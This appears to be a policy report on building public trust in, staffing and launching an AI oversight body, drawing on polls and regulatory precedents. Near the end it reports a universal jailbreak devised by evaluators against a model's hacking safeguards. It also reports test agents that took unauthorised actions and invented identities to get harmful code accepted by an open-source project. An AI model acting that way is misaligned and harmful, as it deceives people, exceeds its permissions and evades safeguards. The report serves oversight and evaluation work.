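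These findings are good evidence that people care more about what AI regulation is for than about who writes it. They are weaker evidence about an independent oversight body, because respondents were not offered one as an option. Rozas and Pérez-Durán, in *Which Agency to Regulate AI?*, tested choices closer to those a founder would face. They had 1,200 people in Spain evaluate invented EU agencies that varied in how member states and interest groups were represented on the board and ethics committee, and in whether the agency's decisions were binding. Their public abstract gives no effect sizes, and neither experiment provides evidence on who should pay for the body.

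The closest evidence comes from other industries. *Varieties of Regulatory Regimes and their Effect on Public Trust* describes two experiments in which 1,195 people learned about a hypothetical financial technology company under one of nine kinds of regulation. People trusted the company more if it had a state regulator than if it regulated itself or faced no regulation. They trusted it even more when the regulator relied on the company's pledges instead of strict oversight, but only if they thought the regulator was trustworthy.

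That last condition is a problem for the White House accord. The accord relies on pledges, and two thirds of Americans lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI. However, the experiment measured trust in the company, and a regulator can increase that trust without making the company safer.

Telling people why a regulator acted can raise trust in the regulator, though not reliably. Leistikow, Verkroost and colleagues told 1,546 Dutch people about decisions by regulators of financial markets, education and health care either to punish an organisation or to be lenient. This increased trust in only two of the three regulators. *Regulators as guardians of trust*, a Dutch experiment with 5,303 people, tested whether a regulator's disclosures about companies increase trust in the industry, and its title describes the positive effect as "contingent and modest".

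### Whether acceptance depends on trust

Advocates of public engagement often say that an oversight body cannot work unless people trust it. In *Political Trust and Climate Policy Choice*, Devine, Stoker and Jennings describe a large body of research with a similar argument about government policy in general, that trust helps people to support policies with high costs and uncertain results.

Trust in government does not seem to determine whether people want AI regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither this trust nor political ideology predicted support for it. Support was higher among people who thought AI was risky and among those who knew more about it. American respondents preferred government rules to company rules, but two months later Pew found that two thirds of Americans lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI.

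Distrust can even increase the demand for rules. In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan, Cahuc and Shleifer found that countries whose people trust each other less tend to have more regulation. People in those countries wanted more government intervention even when they thought their government was corrupt, apparently because they expected businesses to behave worse without it. This is a correlation between countries, and the economists argue that heavy regulation may also discourage trust. But it fits the British and American polls, in which people who doubt the government still prefer government regulation to leaving companies alone.

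Trust matters more when a body needs the public to act. No law made British parents vaccinate their children, so vaccination fell directly when parents didn't believe official advice. An AI oversight body would also depend on trust if it warned people to stop using a chatbot or to install an urgent fix. Only the developer has to obey an order blocking an unreleased model, so the public's influence in that case is indirect, through legislators who can expand or abolish the body.

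### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

Researchers on procedural fairness study whether people accept a decision they dislike if they think the process was fair. The best-known study is Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), for which he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and 804 of them again a year later. Those who considered the police and courts legitimate reported breaking fewer laws. After people dealt with the authorities, their views of the authorities' legitimacy depended more on whether the process had seemed fair than on whether they had got what they wanted. Fairness included a chance to speak, neutral decisions and respectful treatment.

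Tyler's results do not prove that fair treatment caused people to obey. Someone who already respects the police may remember the same conversation as fairer than others would, and law-abiding people may have more pleasant encounters with officers. Laboratory experiments give clearer evidence about cause. In one by Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), students had to meet a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke too late to change anything thought it fairer than those who had no say did.

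This is also a warning, because an authority could hold a consultation after making up its mind and still gain some approval. In O'Neill's terms, the consultation would raise trust without making the authority more trustworthy.

Field experiments have given mixed results. Mazerolle and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia, into two groups. In one, officers followed a script that explained why they were stopping drivers and invited drivers' views. These drivers thought the police fairer and were more willing to cooperate. MacQueen and Bradford (2015) tried a similar approach in Scotland, where drivers' satisfaction fell relative to the control group. How drivers respond to such a script may depend on the police force using it.

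In experiments reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson et al., 2019), people accepted decisions more readily when the process seemed fair, but whether they got the outcome they wanted had a far larger effect. Losing also makes people more likely to call the process unfair, so some of the apparent benefit of fair procedures in surveys comes from people who rate the process as fair because they liked the result.

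An AI oversight body that suspends a popular model should therefore expect the model's users to be angry, however well it explains itself. Most of them will have had no part in the decision and will hear about it from the news or from the developer, which may be planning to sue. Fair procedures are still worth having, because they help the body correct its mistakes and defend its decisions in court. They may also persuade some of the people who lose out, but the evidence doesn't justify expecting them to persuade most.

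### Bodies that few people know or like

Some bodies work with little public attention. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash and recommends changes, but cannot punish anyone. Most passengers probably could not name it, but it depends on the confidence of airlines, manufacturers and aviation regulators, who know its work and can act on its recommendations.

Other bodies work despite being unpopular. Polls regularly place the Internal Revenue Service, the American tax agency, among the least liked parts of the federal government, yet it estimates that Americans pay about 85% of the tax they owe voluntarily and on time. Much of this is because the agency can check what people report. When employers report wages to the agency and withhold the tax, people fail to report only about 1% of that income. They fail to report about 55% of income that nobody else reports,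 though their opinion of the agency is the same in both cases.

The comparison suggests that an oversight body with deep access to developers' records could enforce its rules without being popular. It would still need legitimacy, because a legislature that thought the body had no right to inspect companies could take away its access. Few voters will defend a body they have never heard of when a government cuts its budget or, as happened to CAISI, stops it from publishing.

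An oversight body thus does not strictly need public trust for daily inspection and enforcement. It comes closer to needing that trust when it issues warnings that people must act on, or when powerful opponents want to close it.

### What polls cannot show about an unfamiliar body

Some people will give an opinion on a subject they know nothing about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in and around Cincinnati whether they favoured repealing the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave an opinion on the act, which the researchers had invented. When the Washington Post repeated the question in 1995, it told some people that President Clinton wanted to repeal the act and others that Republicans in Congress did, and many answered according to their party.

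Several British polls cover AISI, which most respondents have probably never heard of. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass*, a survey of 2,911 adults, found that 78% wanted the institute, "or similar", to have real powers to make AI systems safe. In a YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 74% supported empowering the institute as a regulator (ControlAI, *2025 Poll Results*, 2025). Given these similar results, most people probably like the idea of a safety regulator, but the polls do not show that they know the institute is a research body or have considered whether enforcement might damage its access to models.

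With 1,928 respondents, the sampling error on the Ada Lovelace Institute's 89% figure is only about 1.4 points either way, so a larger sample would add little. But the same people might answer differently if the question mentioned delays, costs or the minister who would appoint the regulator. Some of Fathom's questions did mention drawbacks, and 86% of respondents still considered it important to verify AI systems "even if it slows innovation". That makes the support more convincing, though accepting a drawback in a survey is easier than giving up a useful product.

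Polls are also a poor measure of how much people care. A voter may tell a pollster that regulation is urgent and then choose a candidate because of taxes or immigration. Opinions can also change after an accident, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, RAND, Pew and Fathom all did their surveys before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who see more risk in AI prefer safety more strongly, so support for oversight may have grown since then.

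A founder can learn more by testing descriptions of the actual body. The pollster would show random groups different versions, such as one in which ministers appoint the head and one in which a parliamentary committee does, and include a "don't know" option. The poll needs about 1,600 people for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference near 50%. A typical poll of 2,000 people, split in half, could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more. The difference between government and firms in the seven-country experiment was less than six points, so a founder with a modest polling budget should test large design changes first.

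### Signs that trust is misplaced or missing

After the body starts work, people's actions are a better guide to their trust than their ratings. Suppose it warns 1,000 hospitals to disconnect a faulty model and only 400 do so within a week. It has a problem even if 80% of the public say they trust it. The other 600 hospitals may distrust the body, but they may also have missed the warning or had no replacement ready, so the body has to ask them why they didn't act before it spends money on its image.

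Stable trust ratings can also be a bad sign. If outsiders discover that the body passed a model with a serious fault and trust does not fall, people are probably not judging the body by its record. They may trust it too much or not have heard of it. A widening gap in trust between supporters of different parties is easier to interpret. It suggests that people have begun to judge the body by the government that appointed its leaders, and the body should look for the cause before the next election changes which side distrusts it.

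## Earning acceptance through openness and public involvement

An oversight body with strong powers and good staff can still fail if people refuse to act on its findings. It can win acceptance partly by doing accurate work and partly by letting others see and influence that work.

### Who has to accept it

| Group | What it can withhold | What is likely to persuade it |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Action on warnings, reports of harm, political support | Evidence that the body is competent and on the public's side |
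| Developers | Candid information beyond what the law requires, quick repairs | Equal treatment and protection of trade secrets |
| The legislature | Money, new powers, defence against ministers | Regular reports and leaders it can question |
| Other governments | Recognition of findings, access to companies on their territory | Common methods and a chance to check the results |

Pleasing one group may upset another. For example, legislators may want to read the full record of a dangerous test that the developer wants to keep secret. But openness can also help developers, because a company that can read the body's methods can check that its rivals faced the same tests.

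### Six practices and what they cost

The body can start by publishing its methods and findings. In 2001–02 Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA) released the final reports of 225 research projects and ten surveys, according to the National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003). An AI body's report should give the model version, the evaluators' access to it, the number of attempts, the score and the margin of error. If each report took one expert three weeks to write, 20 reports a year would cost about $400,000 at IFP's figure of $350,000 per post, or 0.5% of an $84 million budget. A bigger problem is that developers can train their models on published questions. The body could publish its scoring method and 50 of 500 tasks, and keep the other 450 secret until it retires the test.

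Members should also declare their interests. At a 2026 meeting of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), Britain's fertility regulator, one member declared consultancy work in the fertility sector overseas and another freelance advisory work in the sector. The HFEA also said it would put a recording of the meeting online, according to the minutes (HFEA, 2026). Declarations cost little money, but they reduce members' privacy and may put off some recruits.

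Declarations of interest can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help people guess the value of coins in a jar, and paid some advisers more if the guesses were too high. Advisers who had to disclose this gave even higher figures, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. An oversight body therefore needs recusal rules as well as declarations.

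Showing disagreement lets readers see how firm a conclusion is. The Bank of England publishes how each of the nine members of its interest-rate committee voted. An AI body could let evaluators attach signed dissents to its reports. One drawback is that a developer can quote the one evaluator who thought its model safe and ignore the rest. Admitting uncertainty seems to damage trust less than officials may fear. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that giving a numerical range around a figure lowered people's trust in it only slightly, while saying in words that it was uncertain lowered trust more.

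The body has to hand over some decisions to give the public a real part in setting priorities. The Food Standards Agency's Citizens' Forums gather views on complex food policies to inform the agency's choices (Food Standards Agency, 2018). An AI body that ran 40 evaluations a year could go further and let about 100 people, chosen by lot, pick the subjects of four of them after hearing from experts. Climate Assembly UK, which brought together 108 people over six weekends in 2020, cost about £520,000. A similar assembly would cost about 0.8% of an $84 million budget. The body would also have to accept that some of the four evaluations might cover subjects its experts consider minor.

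People who think the body has treated them badly need someone outside it to complain to. Britain's financial regulators have an independent complaints commissioner, who publishes reports on their conduct. The regulators can reject the commissioner's recommendations, but they have to do so in public. For private AI auditors, Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends complaints and whistleblower procedures, public registers and published disciplinary outcomes. Two or three staff could probably handle a few hundred complaints a year. Developers might use complaints to slow an investigation down, so a complaint should not automatically suspend an order.

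Admitting mistakes is the hardest of these practices, because it gives the body's opponents material to use against it. Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review in which it concluded that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on the bank's weaknesses. It also released supervisory documents that it normally keeps confidential. But the Fed's vice chair for supervision led the review, and an outsider would have had less reason to spare colleagues. An AI body could bring in an outside reviewer whenever it clears a model that later causes serious harm.

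### Findings that would help attackers

If an evaluator discovers wording that makes a model explain how to build a weapon, publishing that wording would let anyone use it. The body can usually publish the result, such as "the safeguards failed in 12 of 200 attempts". Even this shows attackers which model to try, so the body may need to wait until the developer has fixed the fault.

| Compromise | What the public gets | Main weakness |
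|---|---|---|
| Delayed release | Full details after a repair or a deadline | Nobody can repair downloaded copies of a model |
| Summary | The conclusion, how sure the evaluators are, and what the developer did | Outsiders can't check it |
| Cleared reviewers | The opinion of outsiders who have read the full report | The public has to trust the reviewers |
| Digital fingerprint | A way to detect later changes to the report | It gives no information about the quality of the work |

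Software security offers a model for delayed disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. Since 2025 it has also announced, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product is affected and when the deadline falls. The deadline gives companies more reason to hurry than if they expected the flaw to stay secret.

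If a developer replaces its leading model every six months, a 90-day delay in disclosing a failure could keep the details from the public until the model was halfway through its time in the lead. The body could set a deadline of 30 days for ordinary failures and withhold instructions for weapons indefinitely. It should also withhold a working attack on an open-weight model for as long as the model remains useful to attackers.

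Readers who see only summaries have to trust the body's account, so someone independent should read the full reports. Britain has an Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer from outside government who is cleared to read secret material and whose reports go to Parliament. Three such reviewers for AI, each working 30 days a year, would together cost about $140,000 a year at IFP's rate. A legislative committee should choose them, because the body could pick friendly reviewers if it chose its own.

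The body can also publish a digital fingerprint of each full report on the day the evaluators finish it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the file, and changing even one word produces a different string. The reviewers could then confirm that they had received the original. The fingerprint would not show whether managers had pressured the evaluators before they finished, so the reviewers should also interview the evaluators.

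Some officials will want to classify everything, and others may prefer to avoid dangerous subjects. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the United States might then learn about a dangerous capability from an adversary. The body should test for such capabilities and decide afterwards how much to publish.

### Trade secrets

A developer has good reason to hide how it trained a model, because a rival could copy the method, but it may also use trade secrecy to hide bad news. In 2015 Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 of the agency's confidential letters refusing to approve new drugs with the companies' announcements. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, but only one of the matching announcements mentioned this. The FDA began publishing large numbers of these letters in 2025, after removing trade secrets.

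An AI body could send each draft report to the developer and allow ten working days for it to mark passages as secret, with a reason for each. An official outside the evaluation team would decide which passages to remove, and the developer could not mark the conclusions. The final report should state how many requests the developer made and how many succeeded. Readers could then see, for example, that a company had tried to remove 40 passages and had good reasons for only five.

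### The Food Standards Agency

The Food Standards Agency (FSA) shows how far these practices can restore confidence after a disaster. Its chief executive, Pettifer (2026), says in *Our Chief Executive's speech to the International Heads of Food Agencies Forum* that BSE, or mad cow disease, cost the British beef industry £900 million. The government set up the FSA in April 2000 at arm's length from ministers, free to publish advice without their agreement. By law it must consult on its activities and give the public access to its decisions and the information behind them, according to the agency's *Our history*.

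The agency has held its board meetings in public from the beginning, and in 2001–02 about 100 members of the public attended each one. It also put 12 lay and non-specialist members on its scientific committees. When farmers burned carcasses during the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001, it warned that chemicals called dioxins might get into milk. It issued this warning before it had tested any milk, said openly that tests would follow, and wrote to 30,000 farmers near the pyres. Consumer groups praised its handling of the issue.

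The National Audit Office reports that the share of people confident in the agency's role in protecting health rose from 50% in 2000 to 60% in 2002, while the share who had heard of the agency rose from 58% to 76%. Each survey covered more than 3,100 adults, so these changes are far too large to be sampling error. But only a third thought the agency's information was independent and unbiased. In 2002, 28% thought it reflected the government's views and 23% thought it reflected the food industry's.

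Openness may not have caused the rise in confidence. Memories of BSE were fading, and concern about food scares fell from 11% to 4% over the same two years. Krebs (2005), the agency's first chair, cites a 2003 Norwegian study in which Britain had the highest public confidence in food safety of six EU countries. That suggests a strong recovery, though we can't tell from it how much was due to the agency's work.

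Trust fell again twenty years later. Between late 2022 and mid-2023, the share of people who trusted the agency to make sure that food is safe and "what it says it is" dropped from 78% to 69%. The Food Standards Agency's *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System* reports that most of those who stopped trusting the agency said they neither trusted nor distrusted it. The fall coincided with a wider loss of trust in government. Two decades of public meetings had not protected the agency from the reputation of the politicians around it, and an AI body should expect politicians' reputation to affect trust in it too.

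### The fertility regulator

Parliament created the HFEA under a 1990 law, after an inquiry led by the philosopher Mary Warnock. The HFEA's best-known effort to involve the public concerned mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that prevents some serious inherited diseases. Mitochondria supply a cell's energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Doctors replace the mother's faulty mitochondria with a donor's, so the child inherits DNA from three people.

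The government asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought before it decided whether to change the law. Humphris-Bach (2015) describes the consultation in *Public dialogue*, written for Sciencewise, which helped pay for the consultation. Interviewers surveyed almost 1,000 people face to face. The HFEA also held workshops, two open meetings and a focus group for people affected by mitochondrial disease, and received 1,836 responses to an online questionnaire. An oversight group whose members held differing views checked the materials. Watermeyer and Rowe (2013), in *Evaluation of the project*, add that the workshops took place in three cities with about 30 people in each.

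More than half of the people surveyed face to face were positive about the treatment, but slightly more online respondents opposed it than supported it. Watermeyer and Rowe argue that people in workshops could ask questions and think for longer, while questionnaires tend to produce quick reactions. This doesn't explain why most people in the face-to-face survey were positive, since they also had little time to think. A better explanation is that people with strong objections were more likely to seek out the online form. If the HFEA had used only that form, it would have given ministers a misleading picture of public opinion.

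The HFEA's chair, Lisa Jardine, told the government there was "broad support" for the treatment, according to BioEdge's *Three-parent children in UK possible after HFEA report*. Parliament legalised it in 2015, and the HFEA licensed the first patients in 2018, as Wellcome recounts. Doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births in 2025.

The HFEA's *The regulation of scientific developments* (2022), the regulator's view of its own work, credits robust and flexible regulation with helping to build public trust, which then helped innovation. The consultation measured what people thought of the treatment, not whether they trusted the HFEA, but it does show that a regulator can ask the public about a frightening technology and still see it go ahead. Trust may also need new laws. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics wants the government to update the 1990 law because scientific advances are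 testing its limits.

### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, launched an Oversight Board to hear appeals about posts the company had removed or left up. Meta put $130 million into a trust that pays the board's members and staff, added $150 million in 2022, and cannot take the money back. It must carry out the board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's advice on policy.

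Users had sent the board more than a million appeals by the end of 2021. It published 20 decisions that year and overruled the company in 14 of them, so it was clearly willing to disagree with its founder. But it could answer only a tiny share of the people who appealed.

The board also depended on Meta for information. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked the company 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven of them. The company also told the board that cross-check, its special review system for prominent users, affected only a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to reveal that the system had covered millions of users. The board then said publicly that the company had not been fully forthcoming.

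In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the company for making the changes hastily. The board's guaranteed funding let it speak freely but did not give it a say in the company's largest decisions.

There is little evidence on how the board affected trust in Meta. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues (2022), American Facebook users judged decisions about posts more legitimate if they believed an expert panel had made them, rather than an algorithm or a jury of users. Whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who made it. A company-funded AI body might gain a similar modest advantage from its experts. It would still need a legal right to information, because it cannot rely on leaks to find out when a developer's answers are incomplete.

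### The UN's scientific panel on AI

In August 2025 the United Nations set up a panel of 40 experts to publish a yearly assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel does not make or enforce rules, so its influence depends almost entirely on whether people believe it. The panel's founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires members to keep disclosing any conflicts of interest, but does not require anyone to publish what they disclose.

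A week after the panel released its preliminary report in July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that it contained no declarations of individual members' interests. The report named the donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions. It presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point", so readers could not tell what the members disagreed about. It also relied heavily on evidence from developers, despite warning about developers assessing their own models.

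Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this proves anyone captured the panel. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the criticism did not come from opponents of the idea. Tucker and colleagues also asked whether governments could filter the panel's conclusions. The United Nations' *FAQ* is reassuring here, since it says the findings are not subject to UN review or approval.

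The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps these declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC's reports carry great weight, so publishing declarations may not be essential if someone independent checks them. The UN's AI panel started without settled rules because governments could not agree on detailed procedures and passed a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

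It is too early to know whether the dispute has affected public trust. The panel could easily answer much of the criticism by publishing 40 declarations, the size of each donation and a list of the points on which members disagree. Before the panel existed, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* that its reports include all credible positions and that its main expert committee exclude anyone with current ties to industry or government. This exclusion would make conflicts of interest rarer, but it would shut out many of the people who know the newest models best.

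### How wide the remit should be

An AI oversight body could test only for extreme dangers, such as AI systems helping with weapons or escaping human control. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Parents may reasonably ask why a body with access to every leading chatbot never checks how the chatbots talk to children. A wider remit would also give more people a reason to defend the body when a government tries to cut its budget.

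The first argument for a narrow remit is that a broad one would divide the technical staff among too many subjects. If a body with 150 technical posts split them equally among weapons, loss of control, jobs, privacy, children and inequality, it would have 25 for each. These subjects also require different skills, since testing a model's knowledge of viruses is unlike measuring its effect on wages. Many countries already have privacy and employment regulators. Findings about jobs also lead quickly to disputes about taxes and welfare, which could damage the body's reputation for neutrality on technical questions.

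Food regulation suggests that people can trust a body that does not deal with their main worry. In the Food Standards Agency's research, 87% of consumers were highly concerned about food prices, which the agency does not control, yet 69% trusted it to keep food safe. But shoppers can see that prices are someone else's responsibility. If nobody is responsible for children's use of chatbots, people may blame the AI body.

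A wide remit does not prevent disputes about priorities. The UN panel is allowed to study almost any civilian use of AI, but Tucker and colleagues criticised it for concentrating on frontier models and catastrophic risks without explaining why. They pointed out that this emphasis matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members.

A new body would probably do better with a narrow remit and clear links to other regulators. It should publish a list of the regulators that handle privacy, jobs and children, and pass relevant findings to them. If no regulator covers a subject, the body should tell the legislature. A citizens' assembly could then choose evaluations that cover some of what the experts leave out.

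### Whether other governments would accept its findings

A finding that only one country accepts does little to control a product sold everywhere. Nguyen and colleagues expect American allies to have doubts about industry funding, and the Boeing crashes gave foreign regulators another reason to be wary of American certificates.

An international body has the added difficulty of winning acceptance from governments. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) reports that when the UN General Assembly appointed the AI panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. But the United States is home to most of the leading developers. Its representative objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies, according to the Inquirer.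 Ukraine abstained because the expert nominated by Russia reportedly helped to manage a state-owned bank. Britain supported the panel but urged it to publish its rules for using evidence and settling disagreements.

The arrangement used in chemical safety is more practical. In 1981 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began a system in which members accept each other's laboratory data on chemicals if the laboratory used agreed methods and passed government inspections. Companies usually pay for the tests, and each government still decides whether to allow the chemical. The OECD estimates that the system saves more than €300 million a year, mainly by avoiding repeated tests.

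This suggests that governments will accept evidence that industry paid for if they share the methods and somebody inspects the work. If five governments each evaluated the same 20 models separately, at $1 million per evaluation, the total cost would be $100 million. If one government evaluated all 20 and the other four each repeated two, the total would be $28 million.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, so AI testing is not ready for a full version of this system. Governments could begin with the few tests they agree on and invite foreign evaluators to watch the tests being run. Open-weight models are the easiest place to start, because any government can download the same model and repeat the test. A country whose company has failed a test can then check the result instead of dismissing it.

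### Signs of staged consultation and undeserved trust

A consultation is staged if its organisers have already made the decision. The surest sign is that nobody can name anything it changed. The National Audit Office reported that companies, consumer groups and others who attended the FSA's yearly meetings valued them but found it hard to tell whether they had influenced the agency. Some members of the HFEA's Cardiff workshop also doubted that their views would affect the decision.

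*Science and democracy on stage at the Science and Technology Select Committee* (Dimond and Stephens, 2023) describes a pattern in British policy on embryo research, in which institutions hear opponents respectfully, treat their views as those of a minority, and then usually permit the research. The opponents may really be a minority, so this doesn't prove that the hearings are a sham. But opponents who lose every time will see little reason to take part again.

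An AI oversight body can make its consultations easier to judge by publishing beforehand which options are still open and what evidence would change its plans. Afterwards it should list the main suggestions and its response to each. If five consultations produce 200 suggestions and none changes anything, the body is either ignoring people or asking about matters it has already settled. It should also be suspicious if the same few organisations supply most of the responses.

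Undeserved trust is harder to notice because nobody complains about it. The Food Standards Agency's review points out that people in some countries report high trust in institutions that score badly for corruption. In AI, false confidence is most likely to come from advertising. A developer might announce that the body had tested its model when the evaluators had looked only at hacking, and parents might conclude that the model was safe for children.

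The body can measure misplaced trust by asking people what they think it has checked. For example, 60% might believe it tested a chatbot for child safety when it never did. It should state on the first page of every report what it did not test, and publicly correct any developer that overstates what the body tested.

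## Starting in time and judging whether it works

Developers keep releasing models while a new oversight body hires staff and waits for its legal powers. Its founders can shorten the wait by doing some of the work before the law passes. Britain's AISI, which began as a taskforce in 2023, is the best-documented example of how quickly a body can start this way.

### AISI's first two years

The AI Security Institute issued its first progress report on 7 September 2023, 11 weeks after it began work. The table therefore counts from late June 2023.

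| Date | Months from start | What AISI had done |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 2.5 | Recruited an advisory board and its first professors, agreed four research partnerships |
| February 2024 | 7.5 | Taken on 23 researchers since October, begun testing models before release |
| May 2024 | 11 | Passed 30 researchers, published its first technical results |
| November 2024 | 17 | Published a joint pre-release test of an Anthropic model with its American counterpart |
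| About August 2025 | 26 | Built a technical team of 100 |

AISI started with advantages that few founders will have, including £100 million and the prime minister's support. It still took about 15 months to grow from 30 researchers to 100, adding just under five a month. At that pace, a new body would need about 32 months to fill the 150 technical posts in IFP's plan for CAISI.

A new body can save time by using existing testing software. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), AISI made its testing program, Inspect, free to everyone in April 2024, and several other national institutes now use it.

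### A plan for 24 months

Suppose a government sets up an interim body on 1 January 2027, and the legislature passes a law like the SAFE AI Act on 1 July. Most of that Act's measures would apply 18 months later, so the body would get its main powers on 1 January 2029.

| Period | What the body does | What this depends on |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2027 | Appoints a temporary head, borrows ten specialists, tests public and open-weight models, applies for security clearances | A minister's decision and money from an existing budget |
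| April–September 2027 | Hires its first 25 technical staff, begins testing models before release | Developers' consent |
| October 2027–March 2028 | Tests models' knowledge of weapons, publishes draft standards for comment | Clearances, secure computers and the new law |
| April–September 2028 | Sets the formula for the levy, creates an appeals procedure, tries out inspections at willing companies | Permanent funding |
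| October–December 2028 | Reaches about 90 technical staff, rehearses an order to stop a model | Steady recruitment |
| From January 2029 | Demands access, inspects companies and enforces standards | The law taking full effect |

Passing the law by July would be fast. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text when they published their outline on 19 November 2026, according to Rep. Sara Jacobs's office. The 18-month delay is not unusually long, since the EU's AI Act came into force two years before the Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

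Recruitment, clearance and work on public models can run in parallel. If hiring a biologist, clearing her and training her each take six months, she is ready after 18 months when the steps happen in sequence. If she learns the job by testing public models while she waits for clearance, she is ready after 12.

The hardest deadline to meet is the start of the SAFE AI Act's emergency power to stop a model, which would begin almost as soon as the law passed, in the sixth month of this plan. AISI had not begun pre-release testing by its own sixth month. The interim body would therefore need a small team ready to advise on an emergency order by July 2027, and would probably have to borrow most of that team from other agencies and universities.

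An interim body can test whatever developers agree to share, write draft standards, collect voluntary reports of accidents and advise ministers, but it has no power to compel anyone. Ministers may also find it good enough and never ask for a law. More than three years after the taskforce began, AISI still has no legal right to see a model. In September 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI waited 17 days to regain access. The order that creates an interim body should give it an end date, so that ministers have to return to the legislature to replace it or defend keeping it.

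### How many models would come and go

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, version 5.1 of both on 1 September and version 5.2 on 9 November. The releases were about 77 days apart on average. At that pace, the company would release seven more versions during the 18 months before most of the SAFE AI Act applied, and nine during the whole 24-month plan.

Counting only changes in the main version number gives a much lower figure. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra about 13 months later, so 18 months would cover one or two generations. But companies choose these numbers partly for marketing, and a model with only a small version change can bring new dangers. A body that writes its standards in mid-2027 should expect to revise its tests several times before it can enforce them, and the law should let it revise them without a new vote.

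The pace also determines how many evaluators the body needs. One proposed American framework would require CAISI to evaluate every frontier model before release, but would let the developer go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that such a rule binds developers only if CAISI can keep up with them. It counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released a model every 77 days, the body would have about 24 to evaluate each year. With eight evaluators spending four weeks on each model, the work would take about 17 full-time staff. That is an average, and releases bunch together. Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came out within about two weeks of each other, so those two models alone would have required 16 evaluators at once.

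### Activity and effect

An oversight body can keep up with AI releases, run tests, issue reports and hold meetings without having any effect. An effect is a change outside the body that its work helped to cause, such as a developer repairing a flaw, delaying a release or withdrawing a false safety claim.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri call AISI "highly effective" because it has found dozens of vulnerabilities and attracted talented staff, other organisations have adopted its tools, and other countries have copied it. The vulnerabilities are the best evidence of an effect on safety, but how many the developers repaired matters more than how many AISI found.

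AISI's test of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge whether oversight works. Its experts spent six hours devising a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that defeats a model's safeguards across a whole subject. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from confirming that the changes worked, according to Yellow's *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

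Another case had a clearer effect, but AISI's own tests exposed outsiders to dangerous behaviour. In August the institute disclosed that agents in its hacking tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one run, an agent submitted harmful code to an outside open-source project and invented identities to win over the person who had to approve it. A human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' hacking safeguards. Anthropic paused some outside hacking evaluations and tightened its containment, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. AISI also had to change its own methods, as MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* reports.

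Counting repaired flaws can mislead, because a developer that expects a strict test may repair its model before handing it over, leaving good evaluators with fewer flaws to find. A reviewer can avoid this problem by having two teams test the same model independently. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists, the model probably has about 20 (12 × 10 / 6), of which the teams have found 16 and missed about four. The estimate will be too low if some flaws are much easier to find than others, since both teams will find the easy ones.

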